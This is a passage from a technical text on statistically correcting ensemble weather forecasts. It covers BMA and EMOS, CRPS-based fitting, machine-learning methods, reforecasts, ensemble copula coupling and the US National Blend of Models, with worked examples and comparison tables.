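Stephen Jewson, who worked for the company RMS and wanted temperature forecasts for use in industry, sharply criticised an early version of BMA in 2004. In *Probabilistic forecasting of temperature*, he concluded that it was "not a calibration method at all". He argued that it did not move the ensemble mean towards the climatological average as skill declined, and that the single value $\sigma$ had to set the average uncertainty, set how much the uncertainty changes from day to day, and smooth the distribution all at once.

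The split of the variance provides a way to test this. Jewson considered an ensemble whose members are statistically identical, so they have equal weights, and he described the component distributions as centred on the members' own forecasts. If the ensemble has mean $\bar{x}$ and variance $S^2$, BMA then has

$$\text{mean} = \bar{x}, \qquad \text{variance} = S^2 + \sigma^2$$

Jewson was right about this version. The mean has no correction, and the variance can never be smaller than $S^2$, so BMA could not narrow an ensemble with too much spread. In the version published in 2005, each component is centred on $a + b f_k$, which gives

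$$\text{mean} = a + b\bar{x}, \qquad \text{variance} = b^2 S^2 + \sigma^2$$

A value of b below 1 now narrows the spread as well as moving the mean towards the average, which answers the first objection and part of the second. Raftery and his co-authors tested this on a simulated five-member ensemble with twice the standard deviation it should have had. The ensemble's range contained 91% of the observations when it should have contained 67%, and BMA reduced this to 72%.

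However, BMA estimates b from the errors of single members, and the average of five members needs less correction than a single member. In that simulation, BMA's typical error was 3.7 degrees, while the set-up implies that a regression on the ensemble mean could have reached about 3.2 degrees.

Jewson's point about the day-to-day changes also holds. Suppose the true variance is always 4, but the ensemble's variance alternates between 0.5 and 3.5. With b close to 1, BMA sets $\sigma^2$ to 2. This makes its variance correct on average, but it still alternates between 2.5 and 5.5. The alternation does limited harm when the ensemble is badly underdispersed, because most of the variance then comes from $\sigma^2$. It would matter more with a better ensemble. Jewson recommended a normal distribution with one adjustable value for the average uncertainty and another for its day-to-day variation.

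### Ensemble model output statistics

EMOS has this form. The forecast is a single normal distribution

$$N(a + b\bar{x},\; c + dS^2)$$

where the first term is its mean and the second its variance. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation* (2005), also give a version with a separate coefficient for each member, which suits ensembles whose members come from different sources. They acknowledge that Jewson and two colleagues had fitted a similar model to the ECMWF ensemble in 2004, though without testing it on new forecasts.

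Suppose an ensemble has a mean of 12 degrees and a variance of 1, and that past data gave a = 0.5, b = 0.95, c = 1.5 and d = 0.8. The corrected mean is 0.5 + 0.95 × 12 = 11.9 degrees, and the corrected variance is 1.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.3. If we treat the raw ensemble as a normal distribution, the chance of a temperature below 10 degrees is about 2%. After correction it is about 11%, mostly because the distribution is wider.

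The coefficient c is the variance that remains when all the members agree. It covers errors that the members share and differences between a grid box and a station inside it. d determines how much the forecast's uncertainty changes with the spread. The earlier model of a shared error with variance $\tau^2$ has the same form, with $c = \tau^2$ and $d = 1 + 1/M$. If the spread is unrelated to the error, d should be close to zero, and EMOS reduces to an ordinary regression that gives every day the same uncertainty.

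EMOS can also narrow a forecast. With these coefficients, it widens the distribution when the ensemble's variance is below 7.5 and narrows it when the variance is higher. In the original test, 28% of the corrected intervals for sea-level pressure were narrower than the ensemble's range. For Hope Airport in British Columbia on one day in May 2000, the members spanned 13.1 hectopascals, but the corrected 66.7% interval was 4.6 hectopascals wide.

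### Fitting EMOS with the CRPS

Gneiting and colleagues chose the coefficients that gave the lowest average CRPS on past forecasts. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the integral in the CRPS has an exact solution:

$$CRPS = \sigma\left\{ z\,[2\Phi(z) - 1] + 2\varphi(z) - \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}} \right\}, \qquad z = \frac{y-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. A computer can evaluate this quickly for thousands of past cases while it searches for the best coefficients.

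The usual alternative, maximum likelihood, minimizes the average of $-\ln p(y)$, where $p(y)$ is the forecast density at the observed value. This score penalizes large misses much more heavily than the CRPS does. For a forecast with a standard deviation of 1 degree, an error of 3 degrees gives a CRPS of 2.4 and a logarithmic score of 5.4. At 6 degrees, the CRPS rises to 5.4 but the logarithmic score rises to 18.9. A few bad days can therefore make maximum likelihood widen every forecast. In the temperature test, its 66.7% intervals contained 72.7% of the observations, compared with 68.6% for the CRPS fit. The difference in CRPS was tiny, at 1.615 against 1.606.

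The EMOS test covered 39 days between late April and the end of June 2000, and each fit used 40 earlier days of data. The BMA paper reports identical errors for the raw members, so the two methods seem to have been tested on the same temperature forecasts.

| Temperature forecast | 66.7% interval contained the observation | Average width (degrees) | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 28.7% | 2.5 | 2.07 |
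| Each member corrected for bias | 31.1% | 2.4 | 1.89 |
| BMA | 66.9% | 5.3 | 1.62 |
| EMOS | 68.6% | 5.4 | 1.61 |

Bias correction alone gave about two-fifths of the improvement in CRPS but left the ensemble almost as overconfident as before. For sea-level pressure it made calibration worse, which can also happen when MOS is applied to every member. The share of observations that fell within the ensemble range dropped from 53.9% to 40.7%. EMOS raised that share to 65.9%.

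The fitted values of d for pressure were mostly negligible, so in that test EMOS gained almost nothing from day-to-day changes in spread. This agrees with what Hamill and Colucci found for rain, and with Jewson's suspicion that the spread might add little. But when the group removed members that nearly duplicated others, most values of d were no longer zero. The duplicates may have hidden a real relationship between spread and error.

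The table gives no reason to prefer either method for temperature. BMA can represent a forecast with two peaks, as at Packwood. EMOS always gives one symmetrical peak, but it has fewer quantities to estimate. Gneiting notes in his 2014 review that the ranking of the methods in detailed comparisons depends on the ensemble, the variable and the forecast range. ECMWF tried several methods on its own forecasts for individual stations, and EMOS gave the best results for every variable examined.

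### Rain and wind need other distributions

A normal distribution suits temperature and pressure, but not rainfall. Rainfall is never negative, many days have none, and a few days have far more than the average. A suitable distribution has a spike of probability at zero and a long tail to the right.

Separate logistic regressions can estimate the chance of exceeding 1 mm, 5 mm and 10 mm, but their results can contradict each other, with 10 mm coming out more likely than 5 mm. In 2009 Wilks solved this by putting the threshold into the equation. In a simple version, if $\bar{x}$ is the ensemble's mean rainfall and F(y) is the chance of y millimetres or less, then

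$$\ln\frac{F(y)}{1-F(y)} = \alpha - \beta\bar{x} + \gamma\sqrt{y}$$

Suppose $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 1$, and the ensemble mean is 4 mm. The chance of no rain is F(0), or 27%. The chance of rain is 50% for more than 1 mm, 27% for more than 4 mm, and 12% for more than 9 mm. Because $\gamma$ is positive, the chance of exceeding an amount falls as the amount increases.

In *Probabilistic Quantitative Precipitation Forecasting Using Bayesian Model Averaging*, Sloughter, Raftery and colleagues gave each ensemble member a two-part distribution. Logistic regression estimates the chance of no rain from the member's forecast. If it does rain, the cube root of the amount follows a gamma distribution, which allows only positive values and has a longer tail on the right.

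Wind speed can't be negative either, so one version of EMOS uses a normal distribution cut off at zero. If the distribution is centred on 3 metres per second with a standard deviation of 2, about 7% of it lies below zero, and the remaining 93% is scaled up to make 100%. Gneiting gives an example from The Dalles, Oregon, where forecasts of maximum wind speed from eight ensemble members ranged from 10.1 to 13.3 knots. The median of the corrected forecast was 15.3 knots, higher than all eight, and the wind reached 18 knots.

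### Extra predictors and fewer assumptions

EMOS usually uses only the ensemble's forecasts of the variable it corrects, but other variables may help. The ensemble that was 2 degrees too warm on clear nights and 2 degrees too cold on cloudy ones had a correct standard deviation of 2 degrees. Its biases cancel on average, so EMOS doesn't remove them and instead increases the standard deviation to $\sqrt{2^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.8$ degrees to account for them. If developers add forecast cloud cover as a predictor, they can remove both biases and bring the standard deviation back to 2 degrees.

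With dozens of possible predictors, a regression may fit chance patterns in the past data. Boosting reduces this risk. All the coefficients start at zero, and at each step the computer slightly changes the coefficient that improves the fit most. If the computer stops early enough, the unhelpful predictors still have coefficients of zero. *Gradient-Boosted Mixture Regression Models for Postprocessing Ensemble Weather Forecasts* (Jobst, 2024) combined boosting with a mixture of distributions like BMA's, and let the weights change with the predictors. In a test on temperatures at 280 German stations, the mixture alone was only slightly better than a single distribution. The boosted mixture was significantly better than all the other methods tested, including a boosted version of EMOS.

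Quantile regression drops the assumption about the distribution's shape. Instead of a mean and a variance, developers fit a separate equation for each percentile they want. For the 90th percentile q, they minimize a lopsided penalty:

$$\text{penalty} = \begin{cases} 0.9\,(y-q) & \text{if } y > q\\ 0.1\,(q-y) & \text{if } y \le q\end{cases}$$

Raising q by a small amount lowers the penalty by 0.9 times that amount when the observation is above q and raises it by 0.1 times that amount when the observation is below. The two effects balance when the observation is below q nine times out of ten, which is the definition of the 90th percentile. John Bremnes applied this method to rainfall in 2004. Each percentile has its own equation, so the predicted 90th percentile can come out below the 80th, much as separate logistic regressions can give inconsistent probabilities.

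A regression forest also avoids assuming straight-line relationships. Each tree sorts past cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the ensemble mean was above 10 degrees or the forecast wind below 3 metres per second. The computer picks questions that group cases with similar outcomes. To make a forecast, it runs today's ensemble through hundreds of slightly different trees and collects the observations from the past cases that ended up in the same groups. The weighted observations form the forecast distribution. Maxime Taillardat and colleagues applied the method to the French weather service's ensemble in 2016.

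Neural networks usually keep EMOS's distribution but replace its straight-line equations with flexible curves. Stephan Rasp and Sebastian Lerch introduced such a network in 2018. It computes a mean and a standard deviation from many predictors, and they trained it to minimize the CRPS, as in EMOS. Without hidden layers between its inputs and outputs, the network would be essentially EMOS.

### How much do neural networks gain?

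*Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts* (Lakatos, 2026) compared EMOS with three kinds of neural network on ECMWF's 48-hour forecasts for Germany in 2016. Lakatos fitted the methods to 69 of the 99 temperature stations and kept the other 30 aside to test how well the corrections worked in places without past observations. Each method had either two predictors (the ensemble's mean and standard deviation) or 41, which included forecasts of other variables and the station's altitude. With the larger set, she used a boosted version of EMOS. A transformer is a network that learns which other stations are relevant to each forecast. The table gives the average CRPS for temperature, in degrees.

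| Method | Stations used for fitting, 2 predictors | Same stations, 41 predictors | New stations, 2 predictors | New stations, 41 predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 1.14 | – | 1.10 | – |
| EMOS, fitted to each station | 0.86 | 0.78 | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| EMOS, fitted to all stations together | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Basic neural network | 1.01 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Transformer | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.87 |

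At the stations used for fitting, EMOS with two predictors reduced the raw ensemble's CRPS by about a quarter. Adding the extra predictors reduced the remaining CRPS by 9%, and replacing EMOS with the transformer reduced it by another 3%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the simplest correction, and the extra predictors contributed more of the rest than the transformer did.

The networks did poorly with two predictors largely because Lakatos trained them on all the stations together, with no information to tell one station from another. EMOS fitted the same way did about as well. With 41 predictors, the networks could use altitude and location to learn local differences. The transformer was also sharper than boosted EMOS. Its nominal 96% intervals averaged 5.5 degrees wide and contained 95.8% of the observations, whereas those from EMOS fitted to each station averaged 7.0 degrees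 and contained 98.3%.

Local fitting became a weakness at new stations, where EMOS used coefficients from the most similar known station. For wind speed, this gave worse forecasts than no correction, with a CRPS of 1.20 or 1.07 metres per second, depending on the predictors, against 0.97 for the raw ensemble. EMOS fitted to groups of similar stations did best for wind at new stations, scoring 0.77 with the larger set of predictors, compared with 0.84 for the transformer.

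The third network linked stations within 50 km of each other. It did badly on the Feldberg, a 1,490-metre mountain in the Black Forest, probably because the links didn't account for altitude. No method was always best, and combining methods sometimes worked better than choosing one. At the stations used for fitting, a weighted mixture of the local EMOS and transformer forecasts lowered the temperature CRPS to 0.73.

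### Extremes, changing errors and missing information

Extremes are hard to correct because past data contain few of them. Forests and rank-based methods need an added assumption to give any probability to a temperature beyond the record in their data. Gneiting points out the same limit for methods that match forecasts to the distribution of past observations. EMOS can go beyond the record, but its probabilities there depend on the assumed shape of its distribution. Under a normal distribution, the chance of a value more than 3 standard deviations above the mean is 0.13%. Under the logistic distribution, which looks much the same in the middle, it is 0.43%. The choice between them changes the estimated risk by a factor of about three, and a few hundred past cases could hardly show which is right.

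The correction of the mean can also fail in unusual weather. With the coefficients a = 0.5 and b = 0.95, EMOS lowers a forecast of 12 degrees by only 0.1 degrees but lowers one of 38 degrees by 1.4, to 36.6. That may be right if the model's forecasts are too high on hot days. But if the past data came from a cool spring, they provide no evidence about 38 degrees, and the correction could make a good forecast of a heatwave worse.

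All these methods assume that the model will keep making the same kinds of error. A new version of the model, a change of season or a new site for the thermometer can break that assumption. The corrected forecast may then be worse than the raw one, as Lakatos found when EMOS used coefficients from the wrong station.

Correcting an ensemble can't add information about the day's weather that the predictors lack. Suppose no member of an ensemble contains a storm, and in the past a storm followed 2% of such forecasts. A good correction raises the probability from 0% to 2% on all those days, including the one in fifty when a storm comes. In Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score, replacing each stated probability with the frequency that followed it removes the miscalibration term but leaves the resolution term unchanged, because the same days are still grouped together. To distinguish the stormy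 day from the other 49, forecasters need another useful predictor or a better ensemble.

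## What had to be solved before correction could be used every day?

A research test of EMOS or BMA needs one ensemble, some weather stations and a few months of data. A weather service that corrects its forecasts every day must also deal with a model that keeps changing, many users who live far from any station, and some who need a forecast for a whole river basin or a whole day.

### Recent weeks or past decades

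Each upgrade changes a model's errors, so the archive of past forecasts goes out of date. The simplest remedy is a sliding window, in which developers refit the correction every day to the latest forecasts and observations. Gneiting gives 20 to 40 days as the usual length, and the original tests of BMA and EMOS used windows of this kind. After an upgrade, the old version's forecasts drop out of the data within weeks. The correction also roughly follows the seasons.

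A short training window gives only rough estimates. If the forecast errors have a standard deviation of 3 degrees, the average bias estimated from 30 independent days has a standard error of 0.55 degrees. The true uncertainty is larger because neighbouring days have similar weather, but the estimate is still good enough to correct a bias of 2 degrees.

A short window of recent errors is almost useless for correcting forecasts of rare weather. Hamill, Whitaker and Dole (2006), in *Producing High-Skill Probabilistic Forecasts Using Reforecasts*, give the example of a desert site where the model forecasts heavy rain after a month and a half without any similar forecast, so the recent errors contain nothing relevant to today's. Developers could use data from other places, but errors depend on the terrain. On the coast just north of San Francisco, the wettest tenth of the model's forecasts exceeded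 7 mm, while the wettest tenth of observations exceeded only 4 mm, so a forecast of 7 mm should be lowered to about 4 mm. Sacramento, not far inland, needed a very different correction.

Suppose a model forecasts more than 50 mm of rain at some place once every two years. A 40-day window has about a 5% chance of containing such a forecast, whereas twenty years of daily forecasts would contain about ten. No model stays unchanged for twenty years, but a weather centre can produce reforecasts by running its present model from the estimated state of the atmosphere on past dates.

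Hamill and Jeffrey Whitaker built a large set of reforecasts with a 1998 version of the US global model, with grid points about 250 km apart. They ran 15 members for every day from 1979 onwards. They corrected rain forecasts with analogs, a method whose theory they set out in *Probabilistic Quantitative Precipitation Forecasts Based on Reforecast Analogs*. The computer finds the past dates on which the forecast rain pattern over a region most resembled today's forecast, then collects the rain observed on those dates. If more than 25 mm fell on 15 of the 50 most similar dates, the forecast probability of more than 25 mm is 30%.

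The uncorrected rain probabilities from this model had very little skill and were often worse than climatological forecasts, especially in the warm season. The corrected probabilities were skilful and reliable. A long archive mattered most for heavy rain. For amounts above 25 mm, a two-day forecast corrected with 24 years of data was as accurate as a one-day forecast corrected with three years.

Long archives also helped with temperature forecasts for the second week. These had no appreciable skill when their bias was corrected using only the previous 45 days of data. Correcting the bias with 22 years of data gave them some skill, and a logistic regression that also corrected the spread made them reliable as well. Hamill and colleagues found that four years' worth of forecasts, spaced out over two decades, worked almost as well as the full set. Second-week errors change so slowly that 84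 consecutive days contain only about as much information as 20 to 30 independent ones.

### What reforecasts cost

Hamill calculated the cost for a centre that runs 50 members twice a day, or 700 forecasts a week.

| Reforecast set | Extra forecasts per week | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 members, once a week, 20 years | 100 | 14% |
| 10 members, once a day, 30 years | 2,100 | 300% |
| 50 members, twice a day, 30 years | 21,000 | 3,000% |

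He considered the smallest set manageable but thought the largest would be impractical for any centre. ECMWF chose roughly the smallest. It already needed these reforecasts for its monthly forecasts, so using them in the medium range took almost no extra computing. Experiments had also shown that adding years improved the correction more than adding members, and that daily reforecasts were only slightly better than weekly ones.

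A weekly set still contains few cases of heavy rain. It covers a seventh of the days, so it would include only one or two of the ten dates in the 50 mm example. When Hamill tested ECMWF's reforecasts on rain over the United States in 2010, he supplemented the data for each grid point with data from 25 nearby points with a similar rainfall climate.

Reforecasts also offered a way around the dispute over freezing the model. In 2006, Hamill and his co-authors described two arrangements. In the first, a centre would keep a coarse, frozen model with its own reforecasts and replace it every three or four years, while modellers changed the main model as often as they liked. In the second, proposed by Renate Hagedorn of ECMWF and Zoltan Toth, the centre would continuously compute reforecasts with the version about to enter service, about a month before it needed them. ECMWF's weekly reforecasts resemble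 the second arrangement because they always use the current model. Modellers could keep improving the model, but they had to give up some computing time for the reforecasts.

Even a long set of reforecasts has weaknesses. Observations were sparser in the past, so older reforecasts start from less accurate states and have larger errors than today's forecasts. A correction based on them may therefore make today's forecast too uncertain. The observations needed to check older reforecasts may also be missing. Detailed rainfall maps of the United States go back only to 2002, so Hamill could not use earlier reforecasts in his 2010 test. In a warming climate, a forecast of record heat may also be hotter than any in the archive.

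### Gaining two to four days

The 2008 studies of ECMWF's ensemble used reforecasts from a 2005 version of its model. The set had 15 members, run once a week from September 1 to December 1 each year from 1982 to 2001, according to Hagedorn, Hamill and Whitaker's *Probabilistic Forecast Calibration Using ECMWF and GFS Ensemble Reforecasts. Part I*. Correcting these forecasts with EMOS produced the gains of two to four days for temperature mentioned earlier. The gains were generally largest where the original forecasts were poor, such as in mountains and on coasts. The companion study of rain, Hamill, Hagedorn and Whitaker's *Part II*, found gains of two days or more.

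The gain in lead time is how much further ahead a corrected forecast can look while scoring as well as an uncorrected one. Suppose the uncorrected temperature forecasts have an average CRPS of 1.4 degrees on day four, rising by 0.1 each day, and correction lowers the score by 0.2 on every day. The corrected forecast for day six then scores 1.4, the same as the uncorrected forecast for day four, so users can get a forecast of that quality two days earlier.

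The gain in lead time depends on how fast the forecasts deteriorate as well as on the correction. If the uncorrected score rose by 0.2 a day, the same improvement would gain only one day. When forecasts deteriorate slowly, a modest improvement in score can produce a large gain in lead time. Much of the improvement comes from removing local errors that were present from the first day, so a large gain doesn't mean that the model itself has become better at predicting the weather on day six.

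The studies also compared reforecasts with a 30-day window. For temperature, the window did nearly as well up to three days ahead, but reforecasts were much better beyond that. For rain, reforecasts helped at every range, and most for heavy amounts. When corrected with reforecasts, two-day forecasts of more than 10 mm in 12 hours were as skilful as half-day forecasts corrected with the window.

Reforecasts have an advantage partly because they can match the season. A sliding window contains only days before the forecast, so in autumn it always lags behind the season. In *Using the ECMWF reforecast dataset to calibrate EPS forecasts*, Hagedorn (2008) took training dates from before and after the forecast's calendar date, so a forecast for October 15 could draw on late October in earlier years.

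Hamill, Hagedorn and Whitaker report in *Calibration of Probabilistic ECMWF and GFS Temperature and Precipitation Forecasts Using Reforecasts* that the 1998 US ensemble, after correction, was more skilful than ECMWF's uncorrected 2005 ensemble. Correcting both restored ECMWF's lead.

Correction also compared well with combining models. At 250 European stations, ECMWF's temperature forecasts, corrected partly with reforecasts, did better than a bias-corrected combination of four centres' ensembles. For rain over the United States the two approaches were about equally skilful, though Hamill noted that the corrected forecasts were more reliable and the combined ones sharper. With correction, ECMWF also did not have to rely on other centres' data arriving on time.

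### Keeping the weather in one piece

EMOS and BMA usually produce a separate distribution for each place, hour and variable. That is enough to forecast tomorrow's high in London, but not events that depend on several places, hours or variables together. A flood forecaster needs to know whether heavy rain will fall on several parts of a basin at once. A road crew needs the chance of frost and moisture together, because ice requires both. If frost and rain each have a 30% chance, the chance of both could be anything from 0% to 30%, and the separate forecasts can't narrow it down. A wind farm operator needs to know whether calm hours will come together, because they matter more when they do.

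The raw ensemble contains this information, because each member is a complete forecast in which the weather at different places and times fits together. Ensemble copula coupling takes the values from the corrected distributions and the ordering from the raw ensemble. Suppose three members forecast rain at two stations in one river basin, and correction gives a new distribution for each station. The method takes three equally spaced percentiles from each distribution, such as the 25th, 50th and 75th. These are 4, 8 and 15 mm at station A and 2, 7 and 16 mm at station B. At each station, each member then gets the corrected value with the same rank as its raw forecast.

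| Member | Raw, A | Raw, B | Corrected, A | Corrected, B | Corrected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 mm | 3 mm | 4 mm | 2 mm | 6 mm |
| 2 | 10 mm | 12 mm | 15 mm | 16 mm | 31 mm |
| 3 | 5 mm | 6 mm | 8 mm | 7 mm | 15 mm |

Member 2 was the wettest at both stations, so it gets the highest corrected value at both. If the river floods when the total exceeds 30 mm, only member 2 produces a flood, and the forecast chance is 33%. Random pairing would have put the 15 mm and 16 mm values in the same member only a third of the time, so the chance of a flood would have averaged 11%, even though the distribution at each station would have been the same.

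"Copula" is the statisticians' name for the part of a joint distribution that describes how quantities vary together, apart from how each varies by itself. Abe Sklar proved in 1959 that any joint distribution of, say, two quantities has the form

$$F(y_1, y_2) = C\big(F_1(y_1),\, F_2(y_2)\big)$$

where $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the separate distributions and $C$ is the copula. A weather centre can therefore correct $F_1$ and $F_2$ with whatever method it likes and choose $C$ afterwards.

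The Schaake shuffle takes the ordering from past observations instead. Suppose that on three past dates stations A and B recorded 0 and 4 mm, 7 and 1 mm, and 12 and 9 mm. The first date was the driest at A and the middle one at B, the second was the middle one at A and the driest at B, and the third was the wettest at both. The shuffle therefore pairs 4 mm at A with 7 mm at B, 8 mm with 2 mm, and 15 mm with 16 mm, which gives totals of 11, 10 and 31 mm.

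The shuffle's patterns come from real weather and include local effects that a coarse model misses, but the chosen dates may have had a different kind of weather from today's. Copula coupling reflects today's weather, but it assumes that the model represents the relationships correctly. If the ensemble wrongly shows the temperatures at two stations as independent, as in the earlier example, copula coupling keeps the mistake.

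With only a few quantities and plenty of data, developers can fit a formula for the copula and correct the relationship itself. Gneiting expects this to work better than copula coupling for cases such as the two components of the wind at one site. Thousands of places and hours involve far too many relationships to estimate, and there he recommends copula coupling as a simple first solution.

### Forecasts between the stations

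A correction fitted to one station's temperature readings applies to that site, but most people need forecasts for other places. Developers can fit one equation to all the stations or borrow coefficients from a similar one, as Lakatos did. They can also fit each station separately and interpolate the coefficients. The UK Met Office reduced the problem before applying the correction by choosing a suitable model grid point for each site and adjusting its temperature for the difference in height.

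Forecasters can instead correct towards an analysis, the gridded estimate of the atmosphere's state that centres make from observations and a short forecast. An analysis has a value at every grid point, including those over the ocean, but where there are few observations it mostly repeats the short forecast. Gneiting warns that it can miss details stations would record, and that peculiarities of the model may influence the correction. If a model is too warm in a valley without a thermometer, the analysis may be too warm there as well, in which case the correction will remove little of the error.

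### Europe from 2012 to 2015

Few European services were concerned with copulas by 2012. In Gneiting's survey, three services calibrated ECMWF's ensemble instead of only correcting the single forecast, and each used a different method. Austria used EMOS, France used a rank-based correction, and Hungary matched the distribution of forecasts to that of observations. The Netherlands, Spain and Sweden produced probabilities for yes-or-no events. The survey covers only what services did with ECMWF's forecasts, and some were also working on their own ensembles. The German weather service, for example, had a joint project with Heidelberg University to calibrate its regional ensemble.

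In a 2014 review for ECMWF, Gneiting found a strong case for calibrating its medium-range forecasts operationally. He recommended starting with temperature, rain, wind speed and cloud cover, using an established method such as EMOS or BMA. He also advised ECMWF to expand its reforecasts and reassess them together with the correction methods about every five years, because the best design of each depends on the other. He acknowledged that an unsuitable method or too little data could make forecasts worse.

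ECMWF then tested the idea with his group on forecasts from 2002 to March 2014 at 3,000 to 4,000 stations around the world. *Calibration of ECMWF forecasts* (Richardson, 2015) gives the results for Europe.

| Forecast | Best training period | Gain in lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 720 days | about 2 days |
| Cloud cover | 1,816 days | about 2 days |
| Wind speed | 365 days | more than 2 days |
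| Rain in 24 hours | 1,816 days | 1 day or more |

Temperature forecasts became worse at only four of more than 4,000 stations. The gain for rain isn't directly comparable with the larger 2008 figure, because the earlier study scored probabilities of exceeding set amounts, used reforecasts and tested an older model.

Surprisingly, nearly five years of old rain forecasts worked better than any shorter training period the team tried, although ECMWF had upgraded its model several times in such a period. The benefit of more data evidently outweighed the harm from including errors from older model versions. This suggests that developers could have corrected ECMWF's forecasts without either a frozen model or reforecasts. However, the correction made more of the rain and cloud forecasts worse in some periods than in others. Richardson thought model changes might be responsible but did not have enough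 data to confirm it.

The team also compared temperature forecasts corrected using a sliding window with those corrected using reforecasts for the winter of 2013–14, and found no significant difference at any range. The 2008 studies had found a large advantage for reforecasts beyond three days, but they had used a window of only 30 days. The operational reforecasts also had just five members, too few to estimate the spread well. ECMWF was about to start running 11-member reforecasts twice a week. By Hamill's method of counting, that is 440 extra forecasts a week, or 63% of the main ensemble's total.

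The equations gave the detailed single forecast a very high weight for the first few days, and still gave it more weight than an ensemble member on day ten. The best correction used both the single forecast and the ensemble, which had long competed for computing time at ECMWF. Richardson's article ends with plans for further research, including work on extremes and on the links between places and times, but gives no date for issuing corrected medium-range forecasts.

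### The National Blend of Models

The US weather service took a different route and combined many centres' forecasts in one corrected product, the Blend. NOAA's *National Blend of Models* describes it as a common starting point for the national gridded forecast. The Blend's inputs include single forecasts and ensembles from the United States, Canada, Australia and ECMWF. The National Weather Service moved it from experimental to initial operational status with version 3.2, but noted that it did not yet meet every requirement for full operation, such as reaching forecasters on time. Version 4 followed in September 2020.

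By April 2026 the Blend was the weather service's gridded forecast for days four to seven over the contiguous United States, and forecasters made only minor edits to it. For the first three days, local offices started from the Blend and made their own changes. *An Overview of the National Blend of Models (NBM)* (Manikin and Rudack, 2026) describes a system that updates every hour and forecasts up to 11 days ahead. For variables such as temperature, it corrects each input using that input's errors from the past 60 to 120 days and gives more weight to inputs that have recently been accurate at the same forecast range.

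Much of the correction uses quantile mapping. If $F_f$ is the distribution of a model's recent forecasts and $F_o$ that of the observed values, the Blend replaces a forecast x with

$$x' = F_o^{-1}\big(F_f(x)\big)$$

In words, a forecast at the 90th percentile of the model's forecasts becomes the 90th percentile of the observations. On the coast north of San Francisco, 7 mm becomes 4 mm. When both distributions are normal, with means $\mu_f$ and $\mu_o$ and standard deviations $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_o$, the formula reduces to

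$$x' = \mu_o + \frac{\sigma_o}{\sigma_f}(x - \mu_f)$$

A regression such as MOS would also multiply the second term by the correlation r between forecasts and observations, which moves the forecast towards the average as skill declines. Quantile mapping has no such factor, so a single mapped forecast predicts departures from the average as large for day ten as for day one. The Blend therefore relies on disagreement among its many inputs to make the probabilities less certain at long range.

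### How the Blend gets a chance of rain

Hamill, Stovern and Smith describe the method researchers developed for rain in *Improving National Blend of Models Probabilistic Precipitation Forecasts Using Long Time Series*. For each point on a fine grid, the computer takes every member's forecast at the nearest model grid point and the points around it, to allow for rain that falls slightly away from where the model predicted it. It quantile-maps and sorts these values. It then weights each value by how often past observations were closest to the member of that rank, much as Hamill and Colucci had reassigned probability in 1997. Finally, it puts a normal distribution around each value, with a width that depends on the amount of rain, and adds up the probability above each threshold.

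The training data covered the previous 60 days, too few to correct rain forecasts at a single point, so the developers borrowed data from "supplemental locations" with a similar rainfall climate and terrain. This made the probabilities more skilful and reliable than the raw ones, but it blurred some of the detail that mountains give to rainfall in the western states. The Blend later stopped borrowing data, and *Planned Changes to the Winter Suite of the National Blend of Models* (Manikin, 2025) listed plans to resume the practice in version 5.

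Version 5.0 went into use on May 5, 2026, according to NOAA's *National Blend of Models (NBM) Upgraded to Version 5.0* (2026). The National Weather Service's *Upgrade of National Blend of Models Guidance* (2026) explains that all inputs had counted equally toward the chance of rain, but more detailed models now get more weight. Suppose two detailed models have weights of 30% each and four coarser ones have 10% each. If both detailed models and one coarser model predict rain, the new weighting gives a 70% chance, compared with 50% under equal weighting.

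Experts chose the Blend's weights for the probability of rain in advance. Manikin and Rudack explain that the Blend learns weights from recent performance only where a good analysis exists, and that none exists for this forecast. They call the experts' decisions very subjective and want to improve them with performance statistics. The lack of an analysis is only a small obstacle, because rain gauges are enough to check a probability of rain, as the Philadelphia forecasters showed in the 1960s.

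### Trouble at the change of season

The Blend's short training period causes errors when the seasons change. Hamill, Stovern and Smith illustrate this with US ensemble forecasts for Ithaca, New York. In August, when most rain falls in showers, the model forecasts far too much moderate rain, and quantile mapping should reduce a forecast of 10 mm to about 5 mm. In October it should reduce the same forecast only to about 8 mm. With a 60-day window, the correction for an early October forecast relies mainly on data from August and September and may remove too much rain.

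They proposed replacing the window with 18 years of reforecasts and rainfall analyses, grouped by season. This would also make borrowed locations unnecessary. But the proposal covered only the US global ensemble, for which NOAA had produced reforecasts. The Blend has many other inputs, and in 2026 its developers still gave 60 to 120 days as the usual training period.

The first heat wave of the year causes a similar problem with temperature. The correction relies on recent errors from late winter and spring, so it can raise forecasts that are already hot. A small upgrade to the National Blend of Models on July 28, 2026 addressed this by giving older days less weight and including the current forecast in the training sample. The National Weather Service's *Upgrade of the National Blend of Models (NBM) to version 5.0.14* (2026) also reports that the Blend now uses quantile mapping between the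 2nd and 98th percentiles, instead of the 10th and 90th. For more extreme forecasts, it adjusts for the average bias instead of extending a regression line.

The Blend also has trouble between stations. It corrects most grid points towards a national analysis, so odd features in that analysis reappear in the forecasts. At airports and other sites with standard weather reports, it corrects directly to the observations. Where the analysis and the observations disagree, the map shows a "bullseye" around the station.

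Until version 5.0, the Blend's single-value and probability forecasts could also disagree, because they were calculated separately. In one case, the Blend forecast more than 6 inches of rain over sizable areas, and more than 10 in places, while giving less than a 50% chance of exceeding 5 inches anywhere. In a snowfall forecast, the single value was above the 99th percentile of the Blend's distribution at 777 of 8,309 sites. Version 5.0 takes most single values from the probability distribution. It also added joint probabilities for fire weather, such as the chance of humidity at 25% or lower with wind of 15 mph or more.

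## Do better models remove the need for statistical correction?

Statistical correction improved the probabilities from ECMWF's ensemble about as much in 2014 as in 2002, even though the centre kept improving its model. Newer machine-learning ensembles, which learn from past weather instead of solving physical equations, may also need correction. Some are well calibrated on a grid, but tests at weather stations have found too little spread.

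### A gap that did not close

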